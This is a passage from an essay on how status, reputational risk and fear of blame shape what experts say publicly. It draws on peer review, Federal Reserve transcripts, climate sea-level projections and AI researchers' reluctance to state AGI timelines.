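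The experiment used a single paper and an extreme difference in standing. Inoua would also have done somewhat better in ordinary reviewing than the table suggests, because people who accepted an invitation with his name on it were milder judges. Not every mark of status has such a large effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence of bias. A famous person's name may count for much more than a famous university's, though rating an abstract is also a different task from reviewing a paper.

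Journals can hide authors' names from reviewers, but the authors who gain most from being recognised have the least reason to agree to this. One physics publisher encouraged authors to anonymise their submissions but did not require it. More prestigious authors were less likely to do so, according to *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to 57 journals.

### Names and attention

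Huber and colleagues' reviewers had agreed to read the paper, but many ideas fail earlier because hardly anyone looks at them. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) studied this stage at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers write technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, and at the time the organisation announced each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, the clerical staff handled about 80 documents a week and often saved time by typing "et al." in place of some of the authors' names. They did this most just before meetings, so whether a well-known name appeared depended largely on how busy the office was.

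Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as prominent if they had chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a job similar to editing a journal. When the announcement gave all the names, about 5.5% of proposals without such an author reached publication. Having a chair among the visible authors added 10 percentage points. When "et al." hid the chair's name, the advantage shrank to 3.4 points, after adjusting for busy periods, when proposals did worse whoever wrote them. So the visible name accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. In the published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), the figure is up to three-quarters. The estimate depends heavily on only 127 proposals with a hidden chair, but its size is still surprising because the first page of each proposal listed every author.

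A chair's name in the announcement seems to have helped a proposal mainly by getting people to open it. Engineers discussed a proposal on fewer mailing lists when the announcement left out the name. The effect also vanished for proposals from the working groups themselves, which the community was going to read anyway; 47% of them reached publication.

Filtering by name did not clearly favour worse work. Later patents cited the chairs' published documents about as often as other people's. In some of the analyses, the hidden information that mattered was how many documents an author had already published, not whether they had been a chair, and a reader short of time could sensibly use that record. Readers of AI forecasts are also short of time but have no such record, so filtering by name will mostly select people who are well known for something else.

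### What happens when a leading scientist dies

These engineers and economists had all submitted work, but standing may also discourage people from entering a subject at all. That effect is harder to measure because there is no rejected paper to count. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for it in what other researchers did after an eminent scientist died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

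Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper from a scientist's laboratory in the last five years of the scientist's life, an algorithm found related papers by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords. They treated each of the resulting 3,076 clusters as a small subfield. They then built 31,142 comparison subfields in the same way, around similar papers by eminent scientists of about the same age who were still alive. Publication trends in the two sets were similar before the deaths, which makes it likely that the deaths caused the later differences.

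After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline. The increase in non-collaborators' papers was largest among the most cited work, at about 38% for the top 1% by citations, and there was no increase in the bottom quarter.

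Most of these newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but used more recent ideas and mostly cited research from outside it. They generally did not overturn the star's findings. They also published no more in total than before, so their work in the subfield partly replaced other work they would have done.

### Gatekeeping and self-exclusion

The outsiders could have worked on these questions earlier. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had deliberately kept them out by steering grants and journal space towards allies. Only three of the 452 scientists had sat on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The star's eminence did matter. When a star with an above-median number of citations died, outsiders' output rose by about 13%. For the other stars the rise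 was about 4%, which could be chance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that many outsiders had stayed away from a subfield because they were reluctant to challenge its leading figure.

Deliberate gatekeeping more plausibly explains what the collaborators did afterwards. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% if relatively few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, but did not rise if more had. These are only correlations, and subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

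Azoulay and colleagues infer the outsiders' reluctance from patterns of publication, not from asking them. Some outsiders may have feared a public clash with a famous opponent. Others may have deferred to the star's view of which questions were worth asking. Still others may have expected the star's large laboratory to publish first, which is ordinary competition. All three would produce the same rise in papers after the star's death. The reason matters in practice because rotating the members of a grant panel can weaken gatekeeping but does nothing for people who never apply.

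Azoulay and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold in industry or in fields that need expensive equipment, and research on the largest AI models fits both descriptions. Still, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep-learning revolution, cites their research for the view that a field's inertia often depends more on its leaders' position and influence than on their age.

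### Atomic power and neural networks

Two episodes often cited in arguments about deferring to authority are less simple than the usual versions suggest. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking moonshine. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he reasoned that accelerating protons to split atoms took more energy than the splitting released. He was right about that method. A fuller version of the remark limited it to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The wire story that New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian ran two days later, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), left out this qualification.

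The physicist Leo Szilard had recently left Berlin and was in London. In his account, *England 1933*, he was walking through the streets thinking about Rutherford's statement when it occurred to him how a chain reaction might work. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus without an accelerator. If each nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard still needed an element that behaved this way. A colleague recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard tried beryllium without success. Uranium fission, discovered in Germany at the end of 1938, provided the reaction he needed.

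In this case, an eminent scientist's dismissal provoked the person who went on to prove him wrong. We can't tell from this story how many other physicists dropped the subject because of it. The historian of physics John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford did not believe his own remark and secretly advised the British government to keep an eye on atomic energy. If so, people who deferred to his public statement were not getting his actual opinion.

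The second episode concerns the perceptron, an early neural network from the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. No choice of weights lets this form answer yes only when exactly one of two switches is on. Each switch's weight would have to be above the threshold, and the threshold couldn't be below zero, because the answer must be no when both switches are off. With both switches on, the total would then be more than twice the threshold, so the perceptron would wrongly answer yes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a series of limits of this general kind.

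Networks with an extra layer between input and output can solve the switch problem. Minsky and Papert suspected that research on these networks would be sterile too, but they had not proved it. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) shows how the field's official history blurred the difference between what they suspected and what they had proved. According to that history, their book had shown that neural networks could make no further progress, so researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this reading prevailed because it helped to legitimise symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules and symbols, which was then building funding and authority. Researchers could have interpreted the proofs differently, and they rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

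The claim that the book killed the field also calls for some caution, because networks with several layers were hard to train at the time and computers were slow. In the essay *One AI or Many?*, on the website Daily Papert, Papert complained that the standard history had given him a part in something like a fairy tale. Still, a sound proof about one kind of machine does seem to have given more authority to a guess about another kind.

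Neither episode shows how often eminent scientists are wrong when they dismiss an idea. People retell these stories because the authority was wrong, much as Lewis says they remember the mavericks who were right. If leading physicists dismissed a hundred proposals between the wars and were right about 95 of them, a book of famous mistakes would contain only the other five. Such stories also omit ideas that researchers wrongly abandoned and nobody revived, which biases the record in the opposite direction. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to list the dismissals before anyone knew the outcomes, then wait to see which were wrong.

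### When famous people open a subject

Standing can also make a subject easier to raise. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last. That August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was "summoning the demon".

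Some people who had worried about AI for years later credited Musk with breaking the silence. In their account, Hawking's careful tone suggested that it was easy to embarrass oneself on the subject, whereas Musk's remark sounded like a blunder and journalists treated it as one, yet his reputation visibly survived. There is little evidence for this account beyond the order of events, though if true it would be a good example of common knowledge at work. Bostrom's book was attracting attention on its own, and Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. The effect of Musk's money is easier to trace than the effect of his remarks. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial, and grants of that kind give people a professional reason to discuss the subject.

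Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most prominent figures to speak out in 2023, owed their standing to neural networks, the approach that *Perceptrons* had supposedly discredited. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Both men then signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In July Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which researchers had thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

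It is well documented that Hinton and Bengio changed their forecasts and were willing to say so. Hinton's explanation also suggests that even a very famous scientist may feel less free to speak while working for a company. Their effect on other researchers has mostly been asserted rather than shown. Many researchers spoke publicly about extinction that year, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in October 2023. ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 came out in the same period, and would have given researchers a reason to revise their forecasts even if Hinton and Bengio had said nothing. The surveys were also anonymous, so they measured what researchers believed rather than what they would say in front of colleagues.

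An experiment modelled on that of Huber and colleagues could separate a prominent name's effect on people's willingness to speak from its effect on their estimates. It would give AI researchers the same short forecast, with Hinton's name on half of the copies, and ask each of them for their own probability and whether they would state it in public. If the name made people more willing to speak but didn't change their probabilities, more of them would discuss the subject and their estimates would remain independent. If it also moved their probabilities towards Hinton's, more people would speak, but he would have more influence over what they said.

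## Do people forecast differently when they can be blamed for being wrong?

The forecaster who kept her 20% to herself at the workshop was guessing what people would think of her if nothing happened. Economists have studied this kind of calculation since about 1990, mostly among stock analysts, economic forecasters and central bankers. They have good evidence that blame changes what people say in public, leading some to keep quiet and others to exaggerate. Nearly all of that evidence comes from forecasts that could be checked within a few years. Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for forecasts that cover much longer periods, but with weaker evidence.

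### When a warning is worth the risk

Suppose a forecaster can either warn that something will happen or say nothing. If she warns and nothing happens, the false alarm costs her c₁ in reputation. If she says nothing and it happens, the missed warning costs her c₂. When she gives the event a probability of p, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₁, and silence has an expected cost of p × c₂. Speaking is the cheaper choice only if

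p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If a forecaster would be blamed equally for a false alarm and a missed warning, she should speak when she thinks the event is more likely than not. But the blame is rarely equal, because she would take all the blame for a false alarm, whereas she would share the blame for a missed warning with everyone else who kept quiet. If she would be blamed four times as much for a false alarm as for a missed warning, she should speak only when she thinks the event is more than 80% likely. A forecaster who puts the probability at 75% would therefore keep quiet, as would one who puts it at 20%.

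The public's threshold may be far lower. If the public loses 1 unit by preparing for an event that doesn't happen and 50 by being caught unprepared, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 1/51, or about 2%. Between 2% and 80%, the public would want to hear the warning, but the forecaster has a personal reason not to give it.

Her threshold also depends on who has already spoken. If three colleagues have given the same warning and she would split the embarrassment of being wrong equally with them, c₁ falls from 4 to 1 and her threshold drops to 50%. People who credit Elon Musk with making it easier to speak publicly about AI risk in 2014 are in effect claiming that he lowered c₁ for everyone else.

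A forecaster who fears being blamed for a false alarm can in principle say "20%", which isn't one if nothing happens. That helps only if her audience treats the number as a probability, and she may doubt that they will.

### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, gave the classic account of why being wrong does less harm to a person's reputation when others are wrong too. They argued that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know, which economists call reputational herding. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out the key assumption that able people all see parts of the same truth, while less able people see unrelated noise. Even able people can be wrong, because outcomes are partly unpredictable. When two people agree, an observer therefore has some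 reason to think that both are able, even if both turn out to be wrong.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Two forecasters predict, one after the other, whether an event will happen. Each is equally likely to be good or poor, and neither knows which. All good forecasters see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time, while poor ones in effect toss a coin. An audience that takes both predictions at face value will judge the second forecaster as follows.

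| The second forecaster was | Chance that he is good |
|---|---|
| right, along with the first | 65% |
| right, alone | 53% |
| wrong, along with the first | 46% |
| wrong, alone | 13% |

Suppose the second forecaster privately disagrees with the first and thinks they are equally likely to be right. The audience will on average give him a 56% chance of being a good forecaster if he goes along with the first prediction, but 33% if he says what he thinks. He would have to be about 88% sure that the first forecaster was wrong before saying so would be better for his reputation.

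Unlike someone in an information cascade, the second forecaster copies a prediction he thinks is no better than his own. An anonymous ballot would therefore reveal his real opinion.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding required able people's evidence to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it can almost always arise in the same model without correlation. Once an able person has predicted an outcome, that outcome looks more likely, and anyone who wants to seem well informed would like to have predicted the more likely outcome.

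### Rewards for standing out

Forecasters can also gain from being right. According to the handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015), the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, so coming first is much more rewarding than coming second. Forecasters may therefore exaggerate on the small chance that an extreme prediction comes true.

Suppose a newspaper will write about whoever turns out to be right, and will divide the space equally if several people are. Ten forecasters have predicted that an event won't happen, and an eleventh thinks it has a 20% chance of happening. If she agrees with the others, she has an 80% chance of getting an eleventh of the space, for an expected share of about 7%. If she predicts the event, she has a 20% chance of getting all of it, for an expected share of 20%. Predicting the event gives her the larger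 expected share whenever she thinks its probability is above 1/12, or about 8%.

Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening may say nothing when she fears blame, but predict that it will happen when she is competing for attention. Her audience doesn't learn her estimate in either case. Bold claims about AI can win attention in much the same way.

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen formally compared forecasters in a winner-take-all contest with forecasters who mainly want the market to think them well informed. In the contest, forecasts spread too far apart. In the second case, they can bunch around what people already expected. The journal version (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) also found that forecasters who don't know their own ability tend to conform, while those who do may exaggerate their private information to look confident. If people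 learn how good they are over a career, newcomers should stay close to the consensus and veterans should stray from it.

### Young analysts and established economists

Companies soon report the earnings that stock analysts try to predict, so researchers can separate the penalty for being wrong from the penalty for being different. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus, even when their accuracy was no worse. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as we would expect if they understood this risk.

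Agreeing with the consensus does not always help an analyst's career. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to move to better jobs. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered shares their own firm had helped to sell. An employer can evidently penalize errors in one direction more than errors in the other.

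*Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, by the economist Owen Lamont, provides the best-known evidence on economic forecasters. Lamont analysed two decades of year-end forecasts from the magazine *Business Week*, which asked dozens of economists to predict the next year's growth, unemployment and inflation. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told the University of Chicago Magazine that such firms pay forecasters for their reputation, which brings in clients.

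The pattern may not be general. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. The paper attributes the conflict to survey method, because *Business Week* printed each forecaster's name beside the forecast, while the Philadelphia survey keeps individual answers anonymous. If that explanation is right, the extreme forecasts in *Business Week* were meant for an audience, and the forecasters may not have believed them.

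The findings on analysts apply only partly to AI. A brokerage firm knows within months whether a bold forecast was right, yet bold young analysts still fared worse than equally accurate peers who were less bold. An employer can't yet check a forecast of AGI in 2045, so it could give more weight to how unusual the forecast sounds. But few AI researchers are paid to forecast, so they are less likely to lose their jobs over an unusual timeline than analysts are over an unusual earnings estimate.

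### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where a rule change let researchers compare what the same people said before and after they expected outsiders to read it. The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates, usually at eight meetings a year. It has 19 seats, seven for governors based in Washington and 12 for the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to write minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts after five years.

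Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had argued against publication, warning that members would stop trying out half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Members had not asked for the change and most had not expected it, so it is unlikely that a shift in how they wanted to debate caused it.

Formal votes show little of the disagreement on the committee, because members who argue against the chair often still vote with him. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. The US Supreme Court had a similar gap in the late 1800s, when justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of published decisions, according to a study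 cited by Meade (2005), who coded the disagreements that committee members voiced in the transcripts.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used Meade's data to compare the years before and after the change, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan. The counts in the table are for voting members and come from Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*. They exclude 1993 and cover 32 meetings in each period.

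| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions on the chair's proposal | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements | 48 | 27 |
| by governors | 17 | 5 |
| by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal votes against | 35 | 13 |

Spoken disagreement fell by 71% among governors but only 29% among regional presidents. Swank and colleagues suspect that the governors had moved their arguments into private discussions. Governors could talk to Greenspan in Washington before the formal meeting, without the regional presidents. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described the governors' meeting the day before as "a much truer give-and-take". Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to such private discussions. If this explanation is right, the committee lost less disagreement than the transcripts suggest, and readers of the public record couldn't tell.

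### Conformity and homework

Publication might also have made members work harder, because they wouldn't want to be on record as ill-informed. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both effects by using software to sort the speech in the transcripts into topics. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the discussion of the economy, members mostly present views they prepared in advance. In the discussion of interest rates, the chair makes a proposal and the others respond to it, so pressure to conform should be stronger there.

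After 1993, members used 30% more words in the interest-rate discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also cited about 45% more numbers. Prepared speeches seem to have replaced debate. Meyer heard that presentations had once been more spontaneous, and he soon began writing his out too.

These averages could be misleading because the economy was also changing, and because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former regional Fed president, said that a young, career-minded president "who's got a family to feed" would oppose the governors more gently.

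Newcomers did react more strongly. In the discussion of the economy, their use of numbers rose by about 48% relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, and they raised a wider range of topics. In the interest-rate discussion, the number of questions they asked fell by about 52% relative to those colleagues, they covered fewer topics, and their language was less like that of members who dissent. So newcomers prepared more thoroughly but challenged the chair less.

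The evidence that newcomers conformed is weaker than the evidence that they prepared. Hansen and colleagues used the topics a member talked about to infer that member's willingness to dissent. When they instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of spoken dissent, newcomers still appeared to dissent less than veterans after the change, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The overall fall in dissent doesn't depend on the inferred measure, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison.

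To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member is influential if other influential members later take up the topics she raised. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, including over what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. This is plausible, but their method measures influence over topics, not accuracy, and they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

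Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. They too found that disagreement fell after 1993, by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents. But their model implies that publication made the average recommendation more likely to be correct, with better judgements in recessions outweighing worse ones in booms. This was mainly because members with a known leaning, such as regional presidents who habitually wanted higher rates, hid it to look competent and impartial. When people suppress a bias, disagreement falls but the group loses no evidence. However, nobody observes the "correct" interest rate, so the result depends on how accurately the model describes what members knew and wanted.

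Members who dissented were unlikely to change the outcome. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in rates has passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. A dissenter therefore took a personal risk for a small chance of preventing a mistake. A junior researcher whose forecast is unlikely to change an organisation's plans may face a similar trade-off.

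The Fed's experience is an imperfect guide to long-range forecasts because outsiders read its transcripts five years later, when they can see how the economy turned out. A member who was right against the majority can therefore expect some credit. But people who hear a forecast about 2050 will judge it long before they know whether it was right. Prat (2005) showed in a theoretical paper that when observers can see an expert's actions, as distinct from the consequences, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private evidence and do what people expect an able expert to do.

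If so, conformity should be a greater danger for forecasts of AGI than it was at the Fed, but its direction depends on the audience. A researcher protects herself by saying 1% in a department where able people are expected to find AGI far-fetched, and by giving an early date in a company where they are expected to see it coming. The benefit of preparation should carry over better from the Fed, since an audience can tell at once whether a speaker has prepared.

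### Sea level and scientific reticence

Climate scientists have had to make public forecasts that will take most of a century to resolve. The best-known complaint about how they do this is James Hansen's *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). Hansen, a climate scientist, had said in a court case about car emissions that seas were likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer for the car makers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He could not immediately name one, although his conversations and emails with relevant scientists had convinced him that many were deeply worried.

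Hansen suggested several reasons for their silence. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that people treated Mercer's critics as more authoritative. After Hansen published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. He also thought scientists worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns", because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

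Timing matters in the blame model too. If a delay makes a forecaster care less about both a future false alarm and a future miss, by the same proportion, her threshold for warning stays at 80%. But if warning also loses her half a unit of reputation today for sounding alarmist, whatever happens later, the threshold rises to 90% for a near outcome. If she gives a distant outcome half the weight of a near one, the threshold for the distant outcome reaches 100%, and she never warns. An immediate reward has the opposite effect. If warning wins her half a unit of admiration today, the threshold is 70% for the near outcome and 60% for the distant one. Immediate reactions therefore influence a forecast more when it takes decades to resolve.

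Hansen had one striking piece of evidence that scientists' private and public views differed. At a conference in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that greenhouse warming was under way, participants told a journalist that most of them would probably agree with him in a secret ballot. They were bothered that he was saying things they were themselves "reluctant to say". This is close to a direct admission of reticence, though only from a few people at one meeting. Hansen conceded that he did not know how to prove that scientists were being reticent about ice sheets.

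Hansen mainly criticised the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century, but left out rapid changes in the flow of ice because researchers could not yet model them. Hansen objected that the public would take these figures as the whole forecast. The glaciologist Richard Alley, one of the report's lead authors, gave a different explanation for the omission: "we don't know enough to give an answer". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a scientist withholds a number out of fear or because they don't know enough to give one.

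Hansen offered his own estimate. If the ice sheets added 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount added doubled every decade, they would add about 5 metres by 2095, half of it in the final decade. He could not prove that the doubling time was right, but he was confident that the result was far better than an estimate based on a steady rate. The total is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If the amount doubled every 20 years instead, the total would be only about half a metre.

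A news report on BioEd Online described colleagues who disliked what they saw as Hansen's impatience with the normal caution of science. In a discussion on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2008), researchers who were trying to set an upper limit on the ice sheets' contribution said it was reasonable to consider very high rates, but objected to presenting such a hypothesis as a supported theory before anyone had tested it.

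By 2021 the IPCC was projecting a sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. The 2007 range now looks too low, and Hansen's illustration still looks much too high. Either would have misled a reader in 2007 who treated it as a complete forecast.

Some of the caution Hansen met was about wording rather than numbers. He recalls in *Dangerous Reticence* (Hansen, 2016) that an anonymous editorial board member at a leading journal told him to remove "normative" statements, including the word "dangerous", from a later paper. He published it elsewhere. A rule against value judgements differs from a fear of being wrong, but it can also make a serious forecast sound mild.

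### Do cautious forecasts err in one direction?

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) makes a more systematic case for Hansen's view. It reviewed comparisons between past projections, especially the IPCC's, and what happened later. The projections had been too low for several important changes, including sea level rise, and were less often too high. Brysse and colleagues suggest that researchers lean towards low projections because scientists admire restraint, scepticism and lack of emotion, and so demand stronger evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one.

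Brysse and colleagues have better evidence that climate projections tended to come out low than they have for the cause. A projection can come out low because scientists feared ridicule, because they left out a process they could not model, or because a large committee settled on what everyone could accept. Brysse and colleagues also relied on examples that other researchers had thought worth checking, and surprising underestimates may attract more attention than projections that turned out about right. Some prominent projections were too high. In 1990 the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions went on growing unchecked. Warming over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C per decade, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC had assumed.

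Of all the evidence from other fields, the climate case has the time horizon closest to that of AI forecasts. But climate scientists share a model based on physics, and they can use each decade of measurements to help predict the next. AI forecasters have no such model, so they may not agree on which forecast counts as cautious. Some consider a late date cautious because it avoids hype, while others consider an early date cautious because it gives people more time to prepare.

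### How much does being wrong really cost?

People respond to the penalties they expect, and they may overestimate them. If a forecaster thinks a lone false alarm will hurt her four times as much as a missed warning, when the two would really hurt her equally, she will wait until she is 80% sure, although 50% would have been enough. The young stock analysts seem to have judged their risk fairly well, but some evidence suggests that scientists overestimate theirs.

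In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg gave 281 published scientists a scenario in which other researchers repeat a study and fail to get the same result. Those who imagined this happening to their own work expected more damage to their reputation than others inflicted when judging someone else in the same position. Fetterman and Sassenberg also asked how people would view the original researcher's response, and found that admitting the error did less harm than refusing to.

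These were reactions to an imaginary case, and people may be kinder when answering a questionnaire than when sitting on a hiring committee. They may also judge a failed forecast more harshly than a failed replication. People know that honest work sometimes fails to replicate, but someone who wrongly predicted a transformation of the world may look foolish as well as mistaken. The study is a reason to doubt that the fear is fully accurate, but it doesn't show how much a wrong forecast would actually harm an AI researcher.

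Scientists seem to keep quiet about their errors. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) includes 13 such statements. Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed about 300 researchers from several disciplines, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only about a sixth of those said their doubts were on the public record. The respondents were volunteers, so the true proportions could be quite different.

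Fear was only one of the reasons people gave for saying nothing. Some were not sure enough of their doubts, some thought too few people had noticed the finding for a correction to matter, and some did not want to hurt their co-authors. Journals also offer few obvious places to say "I no longer believe this" when there has been no misconduct or clear mistake. Forecasters can revise their views in public more easily, since they can publish a new probability without retracting anything.

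When forecasters might have to admit they were wrong depends on the dates they predict. Someone who predicts AGI by 2029 will have an error to admit in 2030 if it has not arrived. A forecast of 2070 can be proved wrong before then only if AGI comes early, and in that case many colleagues will probably have been wrong too. The forecaster with the earlier date therefore runs a greater risk of being wrong alone, and faces it forty years sooner. If Fetterman and Sassenberg's result holds for forecasts, she would damage her reputation less in 2030 by plainly admitting she was wrong than by arguing that she had meant something else.

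## Have AI researchers kept their expectations to themselves?

AI researchers have had a reason for caution that stock analysts and central bankers lacked, because past forecasts had already embarrassed researchers in their field. Several people close to the field have argued that many researchers privately expected more from AI than they would say. This is plausible, but the survey that comes closest to testing it only partly supports it.

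### A field that had promised too much

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI researchers had not delivered what they had promised, and Britain cut most of its support for the field. A second boom, in programs that imitated specialists by following hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers call these collapses AI winters.

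Some researchers learned to be careful about how they discussed AI's prospects. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, when funding was still plentiful, Drew McDermott of Yale described deep unease among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. They feared that expectations were again too high and that this would end in disaster. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the "lunatic fringe". People at conferences still rolled their eyes at the subject when the company started.

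So a researcher with a bold forecast could expect ridicule, but it is harder to say how many were hiding one. Someone who had watched two booms fail also had decent grounds for thinking AGI was far away. Researchers who believed that would have avoided the subject, as would those who thought AGI was near but were embarrassed to say so.

### The smoke-filled room

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument that embarrassment was keeping people quiet. The essay starts with an experiment that the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

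Students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When each student sat with two actors told to stay calm, only one student out of ten did. In a third version, three real participants sat together, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

If three people had each behaved as they would alone, the chance that nobody raised the alarm would have been 0.25³, or less than 2%. Instead, a group of three was only half as likely to raise it as one person alone.

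Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. He notes that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. If people stayed in the smoky room because a fire seemed too unlikely, they should also stay when an alarm rings, yet they leave. He argues that this is because the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so nobody loses face by getting up. He infers that people in the smoky room mistake their worry about what the others will think for doubt about the fire.

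### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AGI

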